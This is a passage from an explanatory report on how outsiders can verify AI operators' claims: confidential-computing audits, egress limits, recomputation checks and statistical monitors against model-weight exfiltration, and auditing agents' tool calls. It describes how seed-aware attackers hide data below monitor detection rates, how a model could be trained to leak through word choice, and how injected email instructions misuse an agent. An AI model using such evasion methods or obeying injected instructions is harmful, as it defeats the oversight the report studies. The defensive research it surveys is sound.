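The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), describes a plan to store users' context in the cloud, encrypted with keys that only each user's devices hold. Until then the service had erased all context at the end of each task. A TEE will briefly decrypt the stored context when the model needs it. Google's claim will therefore change from keeping no context to being unable to read the context it keeps. A flaw in the TEE could then expose months of accumulated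 context instead of a single request.

Meta and Google both use AMD's SEV-SNP and control the host's software, and several of the recent attacks require only that control. Users therefore depend on some check that rejects servers with outdated firmware. In November 2026, Google again chose AMD over its own Axion processors, this time to host its first AI chip with confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google's audited security software probably runs only on x86, the processor type that AMD and Intel make.

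### What the commissioned reviews found

Meta hired two security companies. NCC Group (2025) began reviewing WhatsApp's message summaries in January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on them. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on Private Processing as a whole. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC reported 21 findings and Trail of Bits reported 28.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. The high-severity findings show how many details have to be right before an attestation supports a claim:

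- Phones did not make sure that an attestation was fresh, or that it came from one of Meta's machines.
- They did not compare the firmware version in the report with the one in AMD's certificate.
- In two findings, the host could feed settings into a confidential virtual machine in ways that compromised it.
- The servers did not verify the attestations of their Nvidia GPUs.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the server image to check it against the source code.
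- The system did not properly separate different kinds of entry in the transparency log.

Requiring the machine to belong to Meta excludes keys stolen from servers elsewhere, but not keys taken from Meta's own machines.

The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), includes a review of Meta's fixes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, though this may not include every finding on the list. If the comparison from late 2025 is right, outsiders still could not fully reproduce Meta's server images months after the review. The weakness in attested TLS that Sardar and colleagues later described also affected Private Processing.

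Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days working for Google in 2025, including 15 person-days on the public report. They made eleven findings, three of medium severity, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings could have let an attacker overload the service. The third was that someone inside Google might identify a user by comparing the times of different messages. Google replied that the large number of users makes this matching difficult. The public report lists all eleven findings as "reported", and Google said it was working on them.

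These numbers don't establish that Google's service was safer than Meta's. The Google review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. Most of the serious problems at Meta were in these areas, namely the virtual machines and the checks that phones made on them.

The consultants also had to take some of Google's evidence on trust. They wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not save users' data in a *core dump*, a copy of its memory for debugging. They lacked access to test this themselves, so Google staff shared a screen, made three programs crash, and showed that no dump appeared. Google said that only those three programs handled raw user data, but Anderson and colleagues could not feasibly verify that no data reached any other program.

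The reviewers also briefly reviewed more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact. Google acknowledged that the rules limiting these contacts guard against accidents but would not stop a malicious program from sending data out. The review is therefore evidence that Google had taken sensible precautions against leaks, but it cannot show that no user's data left.

Each company paid its reviewers and agreed the scope with them. Trail of Bits still reported serious faults, and publication lets others judge the work. But each review covers only the software versions the reviewers examined.

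### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Anthropic's published work in this area describes a design, not a running service. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out principles and risks for running a model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), so that users' prompts and the model's weights stay encrypted everywhere else.

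AI companies have their own reason to build such systems, which is to protect their model weights from theft. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI services by mid-2027 at about 70%. But a company can protect its weights without letting customers verify anything. To support a claim about customers' data, it would also have to publish what the software does and let customers' devices, or someone customers trust, check the attestations.

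### Zero data retention and SOC 2 reports

Most business customers of AI companies get a contract instead of an attestation. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the company promises not to store prompts and answers once it has replied, often with exceptions for legal duties or suspected abuse. The company's servers still process readable text, and the customer cannot see whether a debugging log or crash report has kept a copy. If a company is allowed to store customers' text but promises not to train on it, customers have to trust the company to keep that text out of every future training set.

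Companies often support these promises with a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm produces under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and its *controls*, meaning procedures such as removing a departing employee's access. The accountants judge the controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

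For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. They interview staff, inspect records and examine samples. Customers normally see the report only under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report, such as the one on Apple's preparation of its nodes, is a shorter version for the public.

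Sampling works reasonably well for finding out whether a company usually follows its procedures. It is poorly suited to finding a rare exception. If a control fails in a fraction *f* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the failure rate is 1%, a sample of 25 has only about a 22% chance of including a failure. Finding no failures in the sample would still leave a good chance that the company had broken its promise elsewhere.

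The controls may also not address a customer's concern. An AI company can have a clean SOC 2 report that covers who may enter its offices and change its code but includes no test of whether customers' prompts reach the training team. A customer who wants assurance about training would need to find a control that addresses it and the accountants' test of that control.

Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes the difference as one between policy as a promise and policy as enforcement. An auditor samples evidence that a company kept its promise, whereas an Apple phone checks the server for every request and sends the request only if the server is running listed software.

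However, the phone's check applies only to what the phone sends to Private Cloud Compute, whereas a contract can cover everything a company holds about a customer, including support tickets, billing records and files emailed to an employee.

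## Can an operator show that no data left?

Customers who send private data to an AI service mostly want to know about *egress*, which is any movement of data out of a defined boundary. "No data left" can mean at least four things:

1. *No network connection existed.* The machines that held the data had no link, wired or wireless, to anything outside the boundary.
2. *No traffic went to an unapproved destination.* The machines had a connection, but used it only to reach addresses on a list.
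3. *No forbidden content went out.* Nothing that crossed the boundary contained, for example, a patient's name.
4. *No information about the protected data got out.* Nobody outside could learn anything about the data from what the system did.

Each claim is more specific about the data than the one before. Proving the first would also prove the second and third, at least for network traffic. But few operators can make the first claim, because most AI systems are built to send answers to people elsewhere.

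### Isolated networks and one-way links

The evidence for the first claim is physical, so inspectors have to look at the building and the equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a very strict setup. The draft aims to protect AI models from the most capable states, including attackers who might spend $1 billion on one operation. It calls for an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to any outside network. Staff may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the protected rooms, and engineers must remove or disable the wireless parts of all equipment. Shielding blocks the radio signals that electronics give off, which someone nearby could otherwise pick up.

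An auditor could use much of this as a checklist, but an outsider would need to do the checking. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building.

An air gap also doesn't stop data from leaving on a disk. The draft requires encrypted disks or similar media for large transfers out of the areas that hold the most sensitive models. The first claim could therefore be true even if a courier took a full disk out of the building every evening. To check whether data left, an auditor needs records of the disks and people that leave.

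Some isolated sites bring data in through a one-way link, often called a *data diode*. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back. If the link points inward, an inspector can confirm from the hardware that nothing left through it, regardless of what the software did. A link that points outward, perhaps to send logs to a monitoring centre, is itself a way for data to leave. A system whose only link points inward can't send answers to a user on the other side.

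### Gateways and content filters

When a system has a connection, the best evidence that no data left comes from a gateway that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The gateway can record the destination, time and size of every transfer, and block any address not on an approved list. It must be independent of the operator and impossible to bypass.

Even a perfect record of destinations may not show where the data ended up. For instance, many customers of a cloud storage company share the same addresses. If the hospital has approved such an address, the gateway's record may not show whether a file went to the hospital's account or someone else's.

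To support the third claim, the gateway has to read the traffic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the gateway needs either the decryption keys or a position where the data is still readable. It then becomes another machine that holds patients' records and could leak them.

Thiergart and colleagues build on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue lists several ways to catch data as it leaves. Software can search for sensitive content, check that traffic follows the expected format, and look for unusual volumes. NIST also tells organizations to test their defences by trying to get data out.

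If a filter finds a patient's name in an outgoing message, that disproves the claim that no patient data left. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the sender could have translated, paraphrased or encrypted the records first. The operator can instead make a narrower claim that a gateway reading every message can support, such as "no outgoing message contained a patient number in the standard format".

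### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who has to give data to someone else's program but doesn't want the program's owner to see it. A hospital that uses an AI company's software is in the same position. The customer can tell from bad results that the program does its job badly, but if it leaks the data, Lampson wrote, "there will generally be no indication" of it.

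Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use something that the program can write and its owner can read, such as a file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example was the bill, since the amount charged could reveal something about the data.
- *Covert channels* use something that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

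A covert timing channel depends on when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov puts it in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. An AI service's reply is a legitimate channel, but the delay before it arrives and the choice between two equally good words can each be a covert channel.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because ordinary work such as reading a file involves the operating system, and other programs can notice the effects. A less drastic rule lets the program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer must then control everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, as companies do with purchase orders. To control timing, the operating system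 could make the program run at a fixed pace.

This can slow the program a great deal, so for customers who can tolerate a small leak, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry, which slows the program less. The recent work on AI models described below takes the same approach. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so an operator that has closed every channel on a list has not shown that the list is complete.

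### Why one run cannot settle the fourth claim

Computer scientists call the strictest form of the fourth claim *noninterference*. For a system that makes no random choices, it can be written as

O(x, s) = O(x, s′) for every public input x and all secrets s and s′,

where O is everything that an outsider can observe, including timing. The outsider observes the same thing whichever secret the system holds.

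The record of one run contains only O(x, s) for the secret the system actually held, not for other secrets it could have held, so even a perfect log could not show whether "let's meet at three" gave away a diagnosis.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of how little one output may reveal about the system that produced it. A program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it picks. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the first could not have done, but its every output reveals the secret. An auditor who sees a 1 in the log can't tell which version produced it.

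One bad connection, transfer or message is enough to refute the first three claims. Refuting noninterference takes at least two runs, according to *Hypercontracts* (2021). For example, an auditor could run the hospital's assistant on a real patient's file and then on an invented one, with the same question and the same random numbers. If an outsider would notice any difference, the claim is false. If not, the auditor has checked only one pair of files, and supporting the claim for every pair requires analysing the program itself. For a large language model, that again means showing that the software around the model prevents its output from reaching outsiders.

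The claim must also specify who counts as an outsider. A doctor who asks the assistant about a patient should get an answer that depends on the patient's record.

### Systems that have to answer

If a system's users are outside the boundary, its replies have to cross it. The operator can monitor and limit this channel, but can't close it without ending the service. Even honest replies reveal something about the system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which outsiders used a model's ordinary interface to recover approximate weights or details of its architecture over time.

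An operator can still try to show that no more than a certain amount of data left. The simplest way is to limit outgoing bandwidth. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its connections, whatever method they used. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic restricted outgoing traffic in May 2025 to make it harder to steal all the weights of its models. Anthropic lists this limit among its defences against thieves who don't work for a state.

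Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices. They assume the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, they say, the company needs other defences.

Tight limits can also hinder legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies, since text compresses much better than model weights. The most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the limit, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

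These methods work best for model weights because the weights are very large. A 10 GB limit on outgoing data would still let out 10,000 patient files of 1 MB each, so it protects a hospital very little.

### Recomputing the replies

An operator can set a much lower limit by checking what the replies contain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls the server that runs a language model and hides parts of the model's weights in its replies. An ordinary content filter may miss this, because the replies can read normally. But the defender knows which model should have written them and can run it again.

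A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picks one using random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a *seed*. With the same model, prompt and seed, another server should pick the same tokens. The defence has three steps:

1. A gateway server logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
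2. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the replies.
3. Security staff investigate any reply that differs too much from what the trusted server expects.

The two servers' results don't always match, even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. In the team's experiments, rounding left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions.

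The trusted server has to tolerate these differences, which leaves the intruder some room to hide information. The team calculated how much. If the trusted server would accept any of |A_t| tokens at position *t*, then a reply that passes can carry at most

Σ log₂|A_t| bits

of hidden information, added up over all positions. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit. If 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the limit would average 0.02 bits per token. Without the check, the intruder could send any token in the vocabulary, which is worth about 16 bits. The limit holds however cleverly the intruder hides the information, so the defender doesn't have to guess the method.

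Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B) on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they reduced the hidden information to under 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the check wrongly flags an honest token, with less than 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The first rate could mean up to five false flags in a 500-token reply, while the second would mean about one false flag in every 20 such replies.

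The paper's own example is a model with 1 TB of weights, on a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic would need

1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB per day = 1 day.

With the check in place, the intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 GB a day, without being noticed. The theft would then take more than

1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per day = 200 days.

By then the company may have found the intruder or replaced the model with a better one. A patient's diagnosis doesn't lose its sensitivity in this way, and 5 GB a day is enough to transmit 5,000 patient files of 1 MB each.

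The check takes fairly little compute because the trusted server already has the full reply and can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient. The server can also check a random sample instead of every message. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But a single leaked message among millions would probably not be in the sample.

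#### What the limit assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The log contains every message that left, and nobody can alter it.
- No data leaves by another route, such as timing, a developer's laptop, a backup or a stolen disk.
- The trusted server is honest and does not leak the model itself.
- The intruder can't predict which replies the server will check, and can't influence the seeds.

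The first two raise the problem of completeness again. Recomputing the replies can limit what is hidden in recorded traffic, but an auditor still needs other evidence that no traffic went unrecorded.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the system for a company that wants to catch an intruder, so the company's staff run the trusted server. An auditor who suspects the company would have to run the server themselves and would need a copy of the model, which the company may refuse to share. The server could also run in a TEE, as the paper suggests, but the auditor would then depend on attestation.

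The method has a further gap if the operator is the suspect. The trusted server checks whether a reply is what the approved model would have written. If the operator had trained that model to reveal diagnoses through its choice of words, the recomputed reply would reveal them too, so the original would pass the check. The paper excludes a similar case, in which a model reveals its own weights, on the grounds that this is intended behaviour. The method therefore limits what someone can add to a model's replies but does not establish noninterference.

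### Detecting a slow leak

Rounding errors occasionally produce odd tokens in honest traffic, so a company that checks replies for months will see many of them. If each one sets off an alarm, staff will soon ignore the alarms. If an alarm requires strong evidence from a single reply, a patient intruder may never trigger it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that combines weak evidence from many replies. Warr, who works at Anthropic, was also part of Rinberg's team.

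The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight based on earlier replies. For honest traffic, the average of *A* is no higher than *q*, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The team allowed the same risk again for a bad estimate of *q*, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%.

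A mismatch alone is little reason for suspicion, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. It is more suspicious if the two leading tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding is then a poor explanation. The full monitor averages seven scores, each of which requires a different distance from a tie.

The team tested four models against simulated attackers, using 1,000 sequences of 250 replies for each setting. An attacker who knew the seed could imitate honest variation more closely than one who didn't. The table gives the share of sequences in which the monitor detected the attack. The attackers hid roughly 0.007 to 0.010 bits of data per token at the low rate, 0.017 to 0.026 at the medium rate and 0.030 to 0.047 at the high rate.

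| Model | Attacker without the seed | With the seed, low rate | With the seed, medium rate | With the seed, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms on honest traffic and caught attackers who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. For comparison, the team tried an alarm triggered by the first token that Rinberg's method classed as dangerous. This alarm went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every attacker who lacked the seed. Rinberg's paper left open how to combine evidence across replies, so this result counts against one simple way of using the method but does not affect its limit on hidden information.

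Detection mostly failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each token. Their honest replies contained more mismatches that were far from a tie, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

The 200-day example also uses Qwen3-30B-A3B. The highest rate that went undetected on this model, 0.03 bits per token, is about 0.2% of the 16 bits a token could carry. That is within the 0.5% that Rinberg's team had said might escape notice, so the two papers agree.

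To estimate *q*, the monitor needs traffic from a period when the company knew its server was clean, with the same model, hardware and mix of prompts. A company that fears a future intruder can collect this in advance, but an auditor who suspects the operator may have no such period to use. If the operator was leaking data from the start, the monitor's baseline for normal traffic would include the leak.

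Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the undetected rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter, but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets". A 1 TB model is about 30 billion times larger than a 256-bit encryption key. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the model may need only the key.

### Deleting every copy

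Data that an operator keeps can leave later, so Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between uses. Otherwise the program could save a customer's data and give it to the program's owner the next time the owner ran it. AI companies that store data often promise to delete it afterwards, which is another negative claim, that no copy still exists.

Suppose that a hospital ends its contract and the AI company says it has deleted all the records. An inspector examines the company's server and finds no trace of them. At least two histories fit:

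- The server held the only copy, and the company erased it.
- The company copied the records to a disk in another building, and then erased the server.

The server is in the same state whether or not data has left it, so by Zhao and colleagues' argument about logs, the only sound verdict from inspecting the server alone is "undecidable". Inspecting more machines helps only if the inspector knows every place a copy could be, including backups, debugging logs, employees' laptops and suppliers' systems.

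Encryption can narrow the search. If every copy outside a TEE is encrypted and only the TEE has the key, destroying the key makes all those copies unreadable, wherever they are. The auditor then has to establish that nobody copied the key and that no readable version ever left the TEE. This egress claim covers the whole time the company held the records, so the company has to start collecting evidence on the day the records arrive.

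## Can an operator show that an agent made no unauthorized tool calls?

An agent can do harm without leaking data, for instance by deleting a file or paying the wrong supplier. Its operator may also want to claim that the agent did nothing without permission. That claim is easier to support than a claim that no information leaked, because a monitor can check each tool call as the agent attempts it. But the operator has to define permission precisely, and someone else has to keep a record of the calls.

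### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as "send email", and the arguments each one takes, such as the recipient.
2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
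3. The software carries out the request.
4. The software gives the result to the model, which may then request another call.

Every tool request and result passes through software called the agent's *harness*, so developers usually have the harness write the log as well. If the harness leaves out a call, there may be no other record of the run to compare with the log.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, which are packages of ready-made harness software. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework's own software wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these verdicts and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework with a record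 that met this standard. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit, but not this one.

### What makes a call unauthorized

An agent with a valid password for a mail server can email anyone, even if its user asked it to write only to one lawyer. The password therefore doesn't show that the user wanted a particular email sent. Surapani and colleagues argue for this reason that a system should decide whether to permit each call individually, taking into account who delegated the task, what the call would do, and what arguments it uses.

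The difference between a permitted call and a requested one matters most when an agent reads material from strangers. An incoming email may contain instructions, and an agent that follows them uses its owner's authority for something the owner never requested. The harness would record an ordinary call to a permitted tool.

A call is *unauthorized* if no grant made before the call covers its exact arguments. For an email, the arguments include the recipient and the attachment. In many systems, a separate authorization server issues the grant as a signed token, which gives the auditor a record that the agent did not write.

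Common software does not check by default that each tool call is authorized. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of individual calls unless the developer added a check.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the evidence must also include a tool call's arguments. If an independent server records that a user approved "send email" but doesn't record the recipient, its record is the same whether the user approved an email to a lawyer or to a newspaper. If the policy requires approval of the recipient, no sound rule can return "supported" from that record.

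A person can approve several calls with one grant that lists multiple documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still compare each email with the grant. Zhao and colleagues prefer such grants to constant confirmation requests, which may lead people to approve without thinking. A grant shows that someone approved the arguments, but no log can establish what that person understood.

### One firm's emails in March

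Zhao and colleagues apply their method to an invented firm whose agent summarizes a folder of documents and emails documents to outsiders. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim auditable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must comply with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

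The auditor can use three logs. The agent writes one, the authorization server records grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm, along with a hash that it computes for each attachment. Zhao and colleagues work through five situations:

- **Configuration only.** The auditor has the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step. They show what the agent could do, not what it sent, so the claim about March is *undecidable*.
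- **Three matching records.** For an email on 4 March, the agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded a delivery with the same recipient and hash four seconds later. This email complied with P-7, but the claim about March remains *undecidable* until the auditor has matched all the other deliveries.
- **A confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after its chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log has no grant for it. The claim about March is *contradicted*.
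- **A lost log.** The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Someone may have approved a grant that nobody can now find, so the verdict on this email is *undecidable*.
- **A signed log missing an email.** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. The verdict on it is still *undecidable*, because the account is shared and a person may have sent the email.

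The confirmation on 6 March does not count as a grant because the agent's own interface recorded it. Zhao and colleagues quote an IETF draft on agents' identities, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The auditor has found only that the firm did not follow its own policy, and the user may well have wanted the email sent.

If someone could have approved the press email during the hour the firm lost, the verdict on the claim would also have been "undecidable."

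Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which program sent each email and that an outsider hold a checkpoint of the agent's log. They also suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have blocked the press email instead of just recording it.

### Approval does not control every action

A log of grants records what people decided, but the harness may not carry out their decisions. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), using public workflows for n8n, a program for automating office tasks. They ran each workflow twice with the same content, once choosing "Approve" and once "Reject", and intercepted the resulting actions.

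Of 59 n8n workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out an action after it had been rejected. Three never checked whether the action had been approved, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post. The fourth followed its branch for rejections, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". A reviewer who only looked for an approval step would have passed all four. Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the result does not show how common the fault is in n8n workflows generally.

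An approval can stop being valid before the agent acts on it. In tests with a simulated bank, a user approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve, and another payment then used up the money. Agno, an agent framework, made the transfer anyway in every test of this kind. It also made transfers that the user had approved and then cancelled, because it acted on the old approval before processing the new message. An auditor therefore has to check that an approval was still valid when the call ran, which requires a record of approvals, their conditions and any revocations.

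Harnesses can also fail to carry out actions that people have approved. CrewAI, another framework, carried out only half of 672 approved actions after pausing for an answer. A list of approvals therefore cannot serve as a list of actions, although skipping an approved action would not break a promise to make no unauthorized calls.

The language models did better than the software around them. In 300 tests in which the user rejected an action, none of the three models carried it out.

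### Can anyone detect a false log?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could notice that a harness had written a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a programming agent, and made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

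The team then tested whether careful reading could reveal altered records. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and made one plausible change to a copy of each usable record. Three language models then checked each record for alterations. Two of them each detected 49% of the altered copies, and wrongly flagged 5% and 20% of the originals, respectively. The third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

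Dai and colleagues succeeded by keeping a second record outside the harness. This ledger logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A script then checked the harness's record against the ledger for omitted, invented or changed entries.

In the most convincing test, the team fixed the comparison rules before producing the records. The script found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 unaltered records, and the omissions it reported in 15 of them were real gaps that the team had not created.

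The gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the original reply nor its own rejection, so the record looks complete. In these runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked calls the model had requested, either for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected an argument.

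SWE-agent had refused the calls missing from the record, so the gaps concealed only attempts. They do not undermine a claim that the agent *carried out* no unauthorized call, but the record cannot support a claim that it never *attempted* one. The operator should state which claim it is making.

The script did worse on an earlier set of 115 altered records. It found 109 of the alterations, but under the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Adding more exceptions after seeing the records reduced the flagged originals to one. The later test is better evidence because its rules were fixed beforehand.

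#### What the second ledger assumes

The ledger works only if the harness can't write to it or bypass it. In the later test, the team enforced this by making the program that kept the ledger each run's only route to the network.

A more serious problem for an auditor is that the operator runs the ledger and could rewrite both accounts so that they match. The study assumes that the operator is honest, but the company that supplies the model may have a third copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls in the later test, and each was identical to the ledger's. This is good evidence about an operator that rents its model from another company. It would not help with an AI company that runs agents on its own model, which would hold every copy.

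The ledger recorded whether a program reported success or failure, but not all of its output. The tasks took at most seven minutes each and all ran under one operator, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

### A gateway that every call must pass

An operator can put a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each call against the agent's permissions and keep the log. This is the strongest available remedy because the gateway can block unauthorized calls as well as record them.

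The gateway has to keep its log complete even when something breaks. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a product that decides whether an agent's calls may proceed. Oathpost saves each decision before returning it, and returns no decision if it cannot save it. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's software was in the log.

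For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm each decision before writing it to disk, then crashed the database. In five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received. The hash chain still verified each time, because losing the latest entries leaves the links between the remaining ones intact.

Shaw's log listed every decision, but not every approved call ran. The log included 4,548 decisions that arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting and 287 for requests that got no answer. An auditor who counted these decisions as actions would overstate what the agent did.

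When the gateway is unavailable, the agent's software refuses the call in strict mode, but in Oathpost's default mode it makes the call and records that there was no decision. An operator that uses the default cannot claim that every call had permission, so the auditor needs to know which mode was in force throughout the period.

The strict mode limits throughput. On the laptop Shaw used, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer before delays became too long. That may be plenty for an office assistant but too few for a company with thousands of agents.

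A call may still avoid the gateway. In these tests, Oathpost's agents reached the gateway through a code library wrapped around each tool, and the gateway has no record of a call that skips the library. As with egress, the auditor needs evidence that there was no other route to the tools. An operator can make other routes much harder to use by giving the tools' passwords only to the gateway.

### Receipts from the services that agents call

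The service that receives a call can also act as a witness. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which services sign receipts for what agents ask them to do. It works as follows:

1. The agent's owner gives it an authorization token that contains the owner's public key.
2. The agent presents this token when it calls a service, such as a bank or an email provider.
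3. The service performs or refuses the action. It then writes a receipt with the time, the result and hashes of the input and output.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. An auditor who knows the approved arguments can use the hash of the input to check whether the service received the same ones. One receipt for a payment that nobody approved could refute the operator's claim. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not counting the time to submit it to a public log.

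Missing receipts prove much less than receipts do, because an agent that used only services that issue no receipts would leave the same empty log as an agent that did nothing. Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello, so in 2026 no service issues receipts.

Receipts may also exist without reaching the owner. A log can prove that a receipt is in it, but the prototype cannot prove that a search returned every matching receipt. If the log returns ten receipts when twenty match, each of the ten passes every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. Neither measure would reveal a call made with a different token, because the log indexes receipts by token.

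A dishonest service could withhold receipts or issue false ones on the operator's behalf. Figuera suggests looking for other services that should have witnessed the same action, but this is only a precaution. For receipts to support a negative claim, the agent would have to be able to reach only services that reliably issue them. The auditor would again need something like a gateway to establish that.

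The encryption is designed for an owner who distrusts the operator. If the owner and operator are the same company, that company holds the key to the receipts, and an auditor would need its cooperation to read them.

### Attested guardrails

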